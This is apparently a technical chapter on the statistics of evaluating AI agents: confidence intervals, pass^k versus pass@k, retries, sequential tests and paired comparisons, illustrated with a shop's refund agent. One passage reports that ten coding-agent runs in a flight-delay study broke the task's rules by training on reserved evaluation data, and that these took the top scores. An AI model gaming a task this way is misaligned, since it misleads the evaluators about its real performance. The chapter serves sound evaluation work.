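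The grading errors came from overly narrow checks and unclear instructions. To allow for small variations, the maintainers had run each task three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further result should fall. When all three runs gave the same number, the interval had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Some instructions had more than one valid reading, but the grader accepted only one. The task they removed needed a dataset that was no longer online.

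The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives a manually checked score, 95%, only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code. The same errors may have lowered other agents' scores, so comparing the 95% with their uncorrected scores could exaggerate Opus 4.5's lead.

The maintainers had checked every paper's results by hand before including it, but still missed these errors. The best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks when the benchmark was new, and few of them got far enough to produce a correct answer in an unexpected form. A better agent finds solutions that nobody considered when writing the checks. So after each major upgrade of the refund agent, the shop should read a new sample of failed runs, add any good ones to its hand-written set, and confirm that the case still rejects the bad ones.

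## How many runs one case needs

A case that has passed these checks can still mislead a team that runs it too few times, because the team can only estimate the true pass rate from the runs it sees. Suppose the refund agent passes 18 of 20 runs. The best estimate of its pass rate is 0.9, but an agent with a true rate of 0.8 would pass at least 18 of 20 runs about one time in five. The team therefore needs a range of plausible rates as well as an estimate.

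### Two intervals for one pass rate

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time. The textbook interval for a proportion is p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed pass rate and n is the number of runs. For 18 passes in 20 runs, it extends from 0.77 to 1.03, although a pass rate can't exceed 1. For 20 passes in 20 runs, its width is zero.

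The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every pass rate p for which the observed rate lies within z standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p instead of p̂. Solving that condition for p gives the formula that Bhardwaj uses in AgentAssay:

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

With p̂ = 0.9, n = 20 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 0.70 to 0.97.

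The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses binomial probabilities directly. Its lower end is the pass rate at which 18 or more passes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which 18 or fewer passes would have that same probability. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, which usually makes it wider. Bhardwaj reports Wilson intervals and uses exact ones for his formal guarantees.

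| Passes in 20 runs | Wilson interval | Exact interval | Verdict if the required rate is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.84–1.00 | 0.83–1.00 | Inconclusive |
| 18 | 0.70–0.97 | 0.68–0.99 | Inconclusive |
| 17 | 0.64–0.948 | 0.62–0.97 | Fail by Wilson, inconclusive by exact |
| 16 | 0.58–0.92 | 0.56–0.94 | Fail |

The last column applies Bhardwaj's three-verdict rule, under which a result is "inconclusive" whenever the required rate lies inside the interval. Eighteen passes in 20 don't prove that the agent is good enough or that it isn't, but with only two verdicts the team would have to treat them as proof of one or the other.

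Even 20 passes in 20 runs are inconclusive, so 20 runs can show that the agent fails the requirement but not that it meets it. More runs help only slowly. In Bhardwaj's example, 180 passes in 200 runs are enough to show that the agent meets a required pass rate of 0.85, but the same 90% pass rate over 100 runs would have been inconclusive.

The row for 17 passes shows why the team should choose the type of interval in advance. An agent with a true pass rate of exactly 0.95 gets 17 or fewer passes in 7.5% of 20-run tests. The Wilson rule would fail the agent in all of those tests, and that 7.5% failure rate is well above the 2.5% that one end of a 95% interval implies. The exact interval is safer when a decision depends on one or two runs.

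### How many runs without a failure

An agent with pass rate p passes k runs in a row with probability pᵏ. At p = 0.95, this probability is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.8% for 59. So if all 59 runs pass, the team can say with 95% confidence that the pass rate is above 0.95, because an agent at or below that rate would produce such a streak less than 5% of the time.

This statement is one-sided, which suits a team that only cares whether the rate is too low. Bhardwaj's rule uses a two-sided Wilson interval and requires 73 straight passes for the same threshold.

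*DUCTILE* (2026), a method for running engineering analyses with AI agents, applies the one-sided formula to three levels taken from aerospace materials testing. The table adds two more levels.

| Required pass rate | Straight passes needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 29 |
| 0.95 (added) | 59 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 (added) | 2,995 |

*DUCTILE* recommends far fewer runs, with three during development and at least ten before deployment. Its agent, which prepared load data for a part of a jet engine, passed all ten runs. Ten straight passes show only that the pass rate is above 0.74. That bound may be acceptable for this agent because an engineer remains responsible for reviewing its work, but nobody checks the refund agent's decision before the shop pays the customer.

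A plan that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent with a true pass rate of 0.99 has only a 55% chance of passing 59 runs in a row. The team can allow one failure if it plans 93 runs, or two if it plans 124. It has to choose before the first run, because a team that plans 59 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 93 has given the agent two chances to pass.

The cost of repeated runs depends on the agent. Bhardwaj's 7,605 runs cost 227 dollars, about 3 cents each, so 59 such runs would cost less than two dollars. He estimates that a complex run with a frontier model costs 5 to 15 dollars, so 59 runs would cost 295 to 885 dollars for a single case.

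### Setting the required rate

The required rate should follow from the harm that a failure causes. For a failure that costs money, the shop can calculate it:

highest acceptable failure rate = acceptable loss / (number of such conversations × loss per failure)

Suppose 400 customers a month insist on a late refund, each improper refund costs 80 euros, and the shop can accept losing 1,600 euros a month. The highest acceptable failure rate is 1,600/(400 × 80) = 0.05, so the required pass rate is 0.95. If the shop could accept losing only 160 euros, the required pass rate would be 0.995, and it would take 598 straight passes to show that the system meets it.

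Some failures are too harmful for this approach. If the agent could send one customer's address to another, even one failure in a thousand might be unacceptable, and a test for that rate would need about 3,000 runs. Restricting the tool is then better than testing more. For example, the refund tool could reject any order older than 30 days, whatever the agent requests.

By contrast, a missing offer of store credit does little harm, so a required rate of 0.8 might be enough. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends basing the number of repeated runs on the consequence of one failure in use, the variation in a pilot and the budget, and recording the release rule before testing starts. A team that writes the rule afterwards can easily adjust it to fit a version it already wants to release.

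The judges' errors also limit what a case can show. In the complete refund case, the judges wrongly fail about 5.5% of perfect runs, even with a second judgment on the concepts. A perfect agent would therefore have a measured pass rate of about 0.945, and no number of runs could show that its true rate was above 0.95. The shop can apply the 0.95 requirement to the refund gates alone, since code decides them and they check the named failure directly. For the whole verdict, it can set a lower threshold or correct the measured rate for the judges' errors.

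### All of k runs, or at least one

Two measures describe the results a user gets over k attempts. pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt passes. pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced for work such as customer service, is the probability that all k attempts pass.

If the team knew the true pass rate p, these would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pᵏ. In practice it has c passes in n runs, and estimates them by counting groups of k runs:

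pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and is zero if k is greater than n. With 8 passes in 10 runs and k = 3, there are C(10, 3) = 120 groups of three, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain only passes. The estimate of pass^3 is 56/120 = 0.467. The estimate of pass@3 is 1, because only two runs failed, so every group of three contains a pass.

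Cubing the observed rate gives 0.8³ = 0.512, which is higher because the same passing run can count more than once in a group. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that this shortcut is too high on average for any true rate strictly between 0 and 1, because overestimating the rate by chance raises the k-th power more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. For an agent with a true rate of 0.5, two runs and k = 2, the observed rate is 0, 0.5 or 1 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its square averages 0.375, although the true value is 0.25. The counting formula gives 1 when both runs pass and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25.

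For a single case, this bias matters less than the random error from having so few runs. The Wilson interval for 8 passes in 10 runs is 0.49 to 0.94, so pass^3 could be from 0.12 to 0.84. The bias matters more in an average over many cases, because averaging reduces the random error but not the bias.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) nevertheless preferred the shortcut for a benchmark of 507 business tasks, because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k passes and so can't distinguish between models on hard tasks. They ran every task 20 times. The model Kimi-K3 passed at least once on 93.9% of the tasks but passed all 20 runs on only 68 of them (13.4%). The shortcut puts the second figure at 17.6%, because a task with 19 passes still contributes 0.95²⁰ = 0.36.

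The results also show that the average pass rate for a single run is a poor measure of consistency. GPT-5.4 passed 65.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra passed 58.3%, but GPT-5.4 passed all 20 runs on only 128 tasks, while Astra did so on 231. The simulated customers' wording also varied between runs, so passing all 20 meant handling small differences in what the user wrote.

Pass^k also cannot be calculated from an average over different tasks. One coding agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had an average pass rate of 34.4%. If that rate had applied to every task, the agent would have passed all five runs on 0.5% of them. The measured pass^5 was 15.5%, because the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever. Its pass@5 was 52.9%.

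### Choosing between the two measures

pass@k suits work in which somebody can try several times and reliably recognise a success. A programmer may ask for five versions of a function and keep the one that passes the tests. pass^k suits work in which every attempt counts. Anthropic recommends it for agents that deal with customers, and *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents for business software, reports pass^5 and leaves out pass@k because engineers want an agent that works when they ask.

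Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* that pass@k is "exponentially forgiving", meaning that a fairly low k makes almost any system look good. In his example, a 20-sided die that "succeeds" on one face does so on 5% of rolls, but its pass@100, the chance of at least one success in 100 rolls, is 99.4%. He accepts the measure only where tasks are simple, the evaluator is reliable and no person is involved. His objection is convincing for the refund agent, because a correct refusal in one conversation doesn't undo a mistaken refund in another.

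In the refund case, pass^3 is the probability that the agent refuses the refund in all three of a customer's chats. A refused customer can open a new chat and try again, and needs only one approval. If the chats are independent and the agent refuses 95% of the time, a customer who tries up to three times gets the refund with probability 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%. The shop may therefore need a higher pass rate than its loss per conversation suggests, or a record of earlier refusals that the agent can see.

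### Why retries hide failures

Test software often has a setting that reruns a failed test and reports a pass if any attempt succeeds. With up to three attempts, the reported pass rate is pass@3.

| True pass rate | Passes with up to three attempts | Passes if all three runs must pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| 0.95 | 99.99% | 85.7% |

If a test case allows two retries and passes when any run passes, an agent that gives improper refunds in half of its conversations will pass 87.5% of the time. The retries also make it almost impossible to tell an agent with a pass rate of 0.80 from one with 0.95.

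The setting comes from ordinary software, where flaky tests are common. Bhardwaj cites research in which 2% to 16% of test failures in large projects were flaky. Programmers who rerun such a test usually assume that the program behaves the same way each time and that something outside it, such as a slow network, caused the failure. That assumption is sometimes wrong even for ordinary software, because a fault that depends on timing can reach users too. An agent's own behavior varies from run to run, so a failed run is evidence of what some customers will experience.

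Rerunning is still right when the run produced no evidence about the agent, for example because the test database was down. The test should also include any retries that the product itself makes. If a coding agent writes a fix, runs the project's tests and tries again, the team should count the whole loop as one run. Jarmak recommends that such loops stop at a fixed number of attempts, after repeated identical failures, on infrastructure failures, or when the budget runs out. The test should use the same limits as the product.

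### Stopping early with a sequential test

A fixed plan wastes runs when the answer is obvious early. If the refund agent fails its first five runs, another 54 will add nothing useful. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets the team check after every run and still controls the error rates. Suppose the shop would accept an agent with a pass rate of 0.95 and reject one with 0.80, and will tolerate a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the first and a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the second.

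1. The score starts at 0.
2. For each pass, the team adds ln(0.80/0.95) = −0.172. For each failure, it adds ln(0.20/0.05) = +1.386. These numbers measure how much more likely the result is from the bad agent than from the good one.
3. After each run, the team compares the score with two limits, ±ln(0.95/0.05) = ±2.944.
4. It accepts the agent if the score is at or below −2.944, rejects it if the score is at or above +2.944, and otherwise runs the case again.

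Seventeen straight passes bring the score to −2.92, just short of the limit, so the team accepts the agent after the 18th. Two failures add 2.77, which is not enough to reject the agent, but a third leads to rejection if it comes within the first ten runs. A later third failure may not, because about eight passes cancel one failure. An agent that fails once needs 26 passes to be accepted, for a total of 27 runs.

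By Wald's approximations, this test averages about 28 runs for an agent with a pass rate of 0.95 and 19 for one with a pass rate of 0.80. A fixed plan with the same error rates needs 50 runs and rejects the agent if six or more fail. A sequential test can take much longer than average, so the team may want to set a maximum number of runs and report "inconclusive" if the test reaches it.

Acceptance after 18 runs doesn't show that the pass rate is above 0.95. The 5% limits apply only to agents at 0.95 or better and at 0.80 or worse. An agent at 0.90 lies between them, and the test accepts it more than half the time. To reject agents at 0.90, the shop has to use 0.90 in the formulas instead of 0.80, and acceptance then takes at least 55 straight passes. Most of the drop from 59 runs to 18 therefore came from using 0.80, which is easier to distinguish from 0.95.

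In Bhardwaj's experiment with real models, his sequential test stopped after 22 runs on average instead of 100, a reduction of 78%. That figure holds only for a flawless agent, because every run passed, and an unbroken series of passes leads to acceptance fastest. For distinguishing a pass rate of 0.90 from 0.80, he predicts 52% fewer runs if the agent is good and 69% fewer if it has got worse. The 69% appears to be an error, because his formula gives about 54 runs rather than the 34 he reports. With that correction, the expected reduction is about half in both cases.

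### Why ordinary intervals forbid peeking

Without such a rule, the team must not use the results so far to decide whether to continue. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) call this "peeking" in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* and explain that it invalidates ordinary confidence intervals and significance tests. Each look gives random variation another chance to produce a significant result. With five equally spaced looks, each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

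Their remedy is a group sequential test, a method from clinical trials that suits teams who run cases in batches. The team decides in advance how many times to check the results and uses the same stricter significance level at each check, which keeps the total error rate at 5%. With five checks, that level is about 1.6%. The team can stop when the pass rate is clearly above or below the required rate, or when more runs are unlikely to change the decision. On a leaderboard of image-and-text models, Arviv and colleagues used 80% less data by stopping once a score was known to within 2.5 points. They saved on test questions, so the figure doesn't predict how much a team would save on repeated runs of one case.

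Teams that can't plan when to check their results have two other options. *CELEUS* (2026) uses "anytime-valid" intervals, which keep their guarantee no matter when the analyst stops. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach, where the conclusion depends only on the observed results and a prior belief about the pass rate, not on why the analyst stopped. The Bayesian approach doesn't guarantee the 5% error rates of Wald's test, however, and a poor prior can distort the result when there are few runs.

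### When runs are not independent

All these calculations, apart from simple counting, assume that the runs are independent and have the same pass rate. One run's result must not affect another's, and the agent and its environment must stay the same throughout. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, states that its pass^k estimate describes k fresh attempts only if the attempts are independent and the configuration is fixed.

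A stored reply breaks the assumption completely. Some providers save the answer to a request and return it when an identical request arrives. If the refund agent's replies all came from such a store, 59 runs would be 59 copies of one run. An agent with a pass rate of 0.80 would then have an 80% chance of a perfect score, instead of about two in a million. (Storing only the processed prompt, which many providers do to save computation, is harmless here because the model still generates a new reply.)

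Each run gets a fresh database because data left over from an earlier run can make the next one easier or harder to pass. A refund issued in one run could make the next run fail the database check even if the agent correctly refuses. A note saying "customer asked before, refund refused" could make the next refusal easier. Li and colleagues also give each run its own tool session and conversation.

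Shared limits cause groups of failures. If ten runs start at once and exhaust the server's memory, Anthropic points out, their failures share one cause and say little about the agent. Rate limits and provider outages have the same effect. A standard formula shows how much information is lost:

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs in each batch and ρ is the correlation between results in the same batch. With 60 runs in batches of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of independent runs is 60/2.8, or about 21. An interval calculated as if all 60 runs were independent would be much too narrow.

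The pass rate may also change during the test, for instance if the provider updates the model halfway through. The estimate then describes a mixture of two systems. *Knowing When to Stop* warns that such drift also undermines Bayesian stopping rules, which otherwise allow stopping at any time.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses the effect of shared conditions on pass^k as a warning sign. Suppose an agent passes every run on a quiet server and 80% of runs on a busy one, and the two conditions are equally common. Its overall pass rate is 0.90, so three independent runs would all pass with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. Three runs on the same server would all pass with probability (1 + 0.512)/2 = 0.756. A larger gap between these two probabilities, or failures that cluster in a few batches, is a reason to look for a common cause before trusting the interval.

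Bhardwaj suggests running cases in random order with small random delays, and finishing before the provider is likely to update the model. He also proposes varying the seed and the temperature to avoid stored replies. Varying the seed is fine, but changing the temperature changes the system under test, so it is better to turn off stored replies. The team should also record the time, batch and model version of every run, since Jarmak notes that even runs with a fixed configuration can share caches and services that make their results correlated.

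## Comparing two versions of a system on the same suite

A team usually runs its tests because it has changed something, such as the prompt, the model or a tool, and wants to know whether the new version is better or worse than the old one. In ordinary software, a common release rule is to run every case once and release only if all of them pass. Suppose the shop's suite has 50 cases and the agent passes each with probability 0.95. If the results are independent, all 50 pass with probability

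0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

The rule therefore blocks this agent 92% of the time. It is also nearly useless for finding faults. If a new prompt lowers the pass rate on one case to 0.5, the chance that everything passes falls from 8% to 4%, so the rule blocks almost every release either way. To pass the rule 95% of the time, the agent would need a pass rate of 0.999 on every case.

A suite score is the average pass rate over all cases, so a single failure lowers it without failing the whole suite. But the score also varies, and a team needs to know by how much before it can interpret a difference between versions.

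### Two sources of variation in a suite score

A suite score depends on which cases the suite contains and on how the runs of each case happened to turn out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance into these two parts. For N cases with K runs each, the standard error SE (the typical distance between the measured score and the true one) is given by

SE² = (between + within/K) / N

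"Between" is the variance of the true pass rates across cases. It is large if the agent nearly always passes some cases and nearly always fails others. "Within" is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate of a case, so it is large if many cases pass about half the time. Suppose between is 0.05 and within is 0.12, which fits an average pass rate of about 0.78. For 50 cases, the standard errors are:

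| Runs per case | SE, if the 50 cases represent many others | SE, if only these 50 cases matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Unlimited | 0.032 | 0 |

In the middle column, ten runs per case reduce the standard error from 0.058 to 0.035, and no number of runs brings it below 0.032. Unlimited runs would show exactly how the agent does on these 50 cases, but not how it would do on 50 others.

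Adding cases reduces both parts. The same 500 runs give a standard error of 0.035 as ten runs on each of 50 cases, and 0.018 as one run on each of 500 cases. However, somebody has to write and check the extra 450 cases. Zhou, Wen and colleagues include that cost in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) and find that the best number of runs per case is

K = √( (within × cost of a case) / (between × cost of a run) )

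If a new case takes as many resources as ten runs, the best K in this example is √(2.4 × 10) ≈ 5. If it takes as many as 100 runs, the best K is about 15.

To use these formulas, the team needs at least two runs per case. It estimates "within" by averaging K/(K − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂) over the cases, where p̂ is a case's observed pass rate. It then estimates "between" as the variance of the observed pass rates minus within/K. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs.

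They measured both parts for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs of each combination. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most, compared with 46% in the example above. On about 80% of the problems, the models either passed all five runs or failed all five, so repetition had little randomness to remove. The researchers used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and an agent at a higher temperature may vary more.

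Lowering the temperature to get steadier scores can backfire. In Miller's example, a model's chances of answering true/false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, every chance below one half becomes 0 and every chance above it becomes 1. The randomness within questions disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs can't reduce that variance.

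### When only these cases matter

The lower limit of 0.032 applies only if the 50 cases represent a larger set. According to *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), if a team draws M cases at random from a fixed list of N₀, the between part of the variance is multiplied by 1 − M/N₀. With 50 cases from a list of 500, this factor is 0.9. If the team runs the whole list, the factor is zero because the choice of cases is no longer random. Only within/(NK) remains, and the team can make that as small as it likes by adding runs.

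Which standard error to use depends on whether the question is about these cases ("Did the new prompt damage anything in our regression suite?") or about conversations outside the suite ("Will customers get better answers?"). Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares the narrower question to a driving test whose questions are public, and criticises benchmark reports that base their error bars on repeated runs alone. Even the larger standard error may be too small for the shop, because the people who wrote the suite chose the cases by hand rather than drawing them at random from customers' conversations.

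A common mistake is to treat all 500 runs as independent results. In the example, this gives a standard error of √(0.17/500) = 0.018, about half the correct value for new cases and slightly too large for these 50. Zhou and colleagues found that such pooled intervals were about two times too narrow for new problems and two times too wide for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking were too close to separate. (The intervals for a single case are unaffected, since all its runs share one pass rate.)

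### Subtracting case by case

If both versions run the same cases, the team can subtract the old pass rate from the new one for each case and then average the differences. This cancels much of the variation between cases, because a case that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the case differences divided by √N. In terms of the two sources of variation,

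SE² = (ω² + within(old)/K + within(new)/K) / N

where ω² is the variance of the true differences across cases. Suppose both versions have the same between and within as before, and their pass rates have a correlation of 0.8 across cases. Then ω² = 0.05 + 0.05 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02.

| Runs per case, for each version | SE of the difference, separate sets of 50 cases | SE of the difference, same 50 cases |
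|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.082 | 0.072 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| Unlimited | 0.045 | 0.020 |

Pairing helps only a little with one run per case, because most of the remaining variation comes from the runs. With ten runs per case, pairing cuts the standard error by 40%. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, variation between answers to the same question is usually larger than variation between questions. Without pairing or repeated answers, a typical pair of models has to differ by about 11 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, for the difference to be significant. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

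Repeated runs therefore help much more when comparing two versions than when scoring one. This explains most of the apparent conflict with Zhou and colleagues, who scored single models. Wang's data come only from tasks with checkable answers, so the results may differ for replies that need a judge.

Pairing works only if both versions face the same situation. Jarmak rejected one of her own designs because it altered the code repository for one system but not for the other, although both tasks had the same label. The shop's two versions therefore need the same starting state, customer messages and judge. A judge that prefers one version's style still distorts the comparison. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that adding judges reduces this error, but adding cases does not. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends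 reporting how the result changes with choices such as the temperature and the scoring method, since repeating one design can't average out their effects.

The team can use a permutation test to check whether a paired difference is significant. If the change had no effect, each case's difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. A program therefore flips the signs at random thousands of times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides this test in a Python library, along with McNemar's test for cases that each version ran once. McNemar's test uses only the cases where the two results differ. If six cases went from fail to pass and two from pass to fail, the evidence of an improvement is very weak, because eight coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 29% of the time.

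Jarmak gives an example of how one task can create a lead. In a family of five tasks, one configuration scored 0.054 higher on average than another after a single run. A gain of 0.300 on one task added 0.060 to the average, more than the whole lead. After three runs per configuration, the two scored the same on that task, and the lead fell to 0.0035.

### Cases that fail together

Rewordings of the same refund request tend to pass or fail together, like runs in the same batch, so the formula for the effective number of runs applies to them too. If the shop's 50 cases are ten scenarios with five rewordings each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the suite is equivalent to 50/(1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 17 independent cases. The standard error is then about 1.7 times what it would be if all 50 cases were independent.

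Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors. The correction adds a term for every pair of related cases:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/N²) Σ (s(i) − s̄)(s(j) − s̄)

Here s(i) and s(j) are the scores of two different cases in the same group, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If related cases tend to score above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.9 times the ordinary one on a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages.

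For groups of equal size, the team can also average the results within each scenario and treat the scenario as one case. It can also resample whole groups. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote 30 questions with six paraphrases each and calculated confidence intervals by resampling the questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together. To compare two versions, the team can apply the same methods to the differences between the versions on each case.

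### How large a comparison has to be

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Before running anything, the team should choose the smallest difference δ that would change its decision. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases is

N = 2.8² × (ω² + within(old)/K + within(new)/K) / δ²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the power. In the example, detecting a 5-point difference with ten runs per case takes about 140 cases. With only 50 cases, the smallest detectable difference is 20 points at one run per case and 8 points at ten. If only these 50 cases matter, ω² drops out, and 15 runs per case for each version are enough to detect a 5-point difference.

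For a case with no randomness within questions, Miller calculates that a new benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point difference. This number is too high because of an arithmetic slip. Two variances of 1/12 with a correlation of 0.5 give ω² = 1/12, not the 1/9 he uses, so the benchmark needs about 730 questions.

Two versions can still differ in quality when the test finds no significant difference. To show how large a change the test could have missed, Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. Suppose the new refund agent scores 1 point lower on the 50 cases, with ten runs each. If only these cases matter, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, and the interval runs from −4.6 to +2.6 points. Any drop on this suite is therefore probably below 5 points, and the shop can release the agent if it can accept a drop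 of that size.

Kaplan also compares each model with itself, which is a good way to check the whole procedure. On one set of questions, two samples from the same system differed significantly for 2 of 40 models and settings, as expected at a 5% error rate. A team can do the same by running the old version twice and comparing the results. If such comparisons often show a significant difference, the runs probably aren't independent or the standard error is too small.

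### 60,000 runs of coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much a benchmark score varies across repeated runs of the same agent. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They also used the resulting 60,000 transcripts to find where runs diverge.

For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym scaffold scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't lower it for any of the six agents. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two scores from the same agent differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. A published improvement of 2 or 3 points is therefore weak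 evidence if each system ran the benchmark only once.

To detect an improvement of δ with 80% power, each agent has to run the whole benchmark n = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / δ)² times.

| Improvement to detect | Standard deviation 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The standard deviation comes from repeating the same 500 tasks, so nine repetitions can show that an agent improved by 2 points on this benchmark but not that it would improve on other software bugs.

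They also don't carry over to smaller suites. Nine repetitions of 500 tasks are 4,500 runs for each agent. A suite of 50 cases with the same randomness within cases would have a standard deviation of 4.7 points instead of 1.5. Detecting a 2-point gain would then take almost 90 repetitions, or about 4,400 runs. For a fixed set of cases, the total number of runs determines the precision, so a smaller suite needs about as many runs to detect the same difference.

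### 584 runs of one task

An average over 500 tasks hides how much the results of a single task vary. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studies one task in depth. An agent edits a working program to improve its predictions of which US flights will leave late. The score is the program's AUC on a million flights that no agent saw. AUC is the probability that the program ranks a late flight above one that left on time. The original program scored 0.7148.

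They made 584 runs in three studies:

- 116 runs compared six agent programs on six model endpoints, with about three runs per pairing.
- 312 runs repeated six pairings (three agent programs with two models) 52 times each.
- 156 runs repeated the same three agent programs 52 times each with a larger model.

In the 312-run study, the average scores of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs of the same pairing. The researchers compared every set of three runs from one pairing with every set of three from another on the same model. The pairing with the lower long-run average came out ahead in 28% to 44% of these comparisons, depending on which two pairings were compared, whereas choosing at random would pick it 50% of the time.

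They estimate that telling apart two agent programs running on the same model would take between 39 and 113 runs of each. Their formula, 16 × (standard deviation/difference)², is nearly the same as Bjarnason and colleagues', since 2 × 2.8² is about 16. These estimates are probably too low for planning because they are based on the largest gaps found in the data.

The design could still detect a real effect. The larger model scored 0.0091 higher on average, a difference of seven standard errors. Even so, the smaller model would score higher in 28% of comparisons that used one run of each. The gain also varied by agent program. It was 0.0152 with one and 0.0067 and 0.0055 with the other two, so the result of a model upgrade with one agent program may not hold with another.

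Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules. Five trained the program on labelled data reserved for evaluation, and five calculated features from the batch of flights that the program was supposed to score. These ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. Removing them lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but barely changed the gap between the pairings' averages. A team that chose the highest-scoring run would have chosen one that broke the rules, which is a strong reason to apply gates before ranking results.

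A few runs weren't enough to rank the pairings, but they were useful for getting a good program. The best of three attempts, after discarding any that broke the rules, had a median score 0.0081 higher than a single attempt. Like pass@k, this gain matters only where a team can choose among several attempts.

The programs kept only a third of their improvement over the original when tested on flights from the following year. All the figures come from one task, so other tasks may need far fewer or far more runs. Still, the figures show how poorly a small comparison can perform, even with precise scoring.

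### Testing many differences at once

If the team tests each of the shop's 50 cases for a change at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. Holm's method keeps this chance at 5% or less. The team sorts the p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed) from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. Only the differences before that point count as significant.

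The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict, limiting the expected share of false alarms among the differences that the team reports. Holm's method is better for deciding whether to block a release, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a list of cases whose transcripts somebody will read anyway.

The correction should include every comparison the team made, even those it doesn't report. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant. One was a gap of 0.8 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which would have been significant at the 5% level without the correction. The results for individual questions weren't public, so he couldn't pair the scores by question, and a paired test might have separated more of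 the models.

### Results for each capability

An average can stay the same while one behaviour gets much worse. In this invented example, the shop runs 50 cases ten times on each version and groups them by the question the agent has to settle.

| Capability | Cases | Old version | New version | Largest drop in one case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the age of the order | 15 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.2 |
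| Applying the refund policy | 15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.3 |
| Holding firm when the customer insists | 10 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| Offering an alternative | 10 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.2 |
| All cases | 50 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.9 |

The overall score hasn't changed, but the agent now gives in much more often in the test case where the customer threatens a bad review. The old version passed all ten runs of that case and the new version passed one. A drop of 0.9 in one of 50 cases lowers the suite score by only 0.018, and small gains in other cases offset it.

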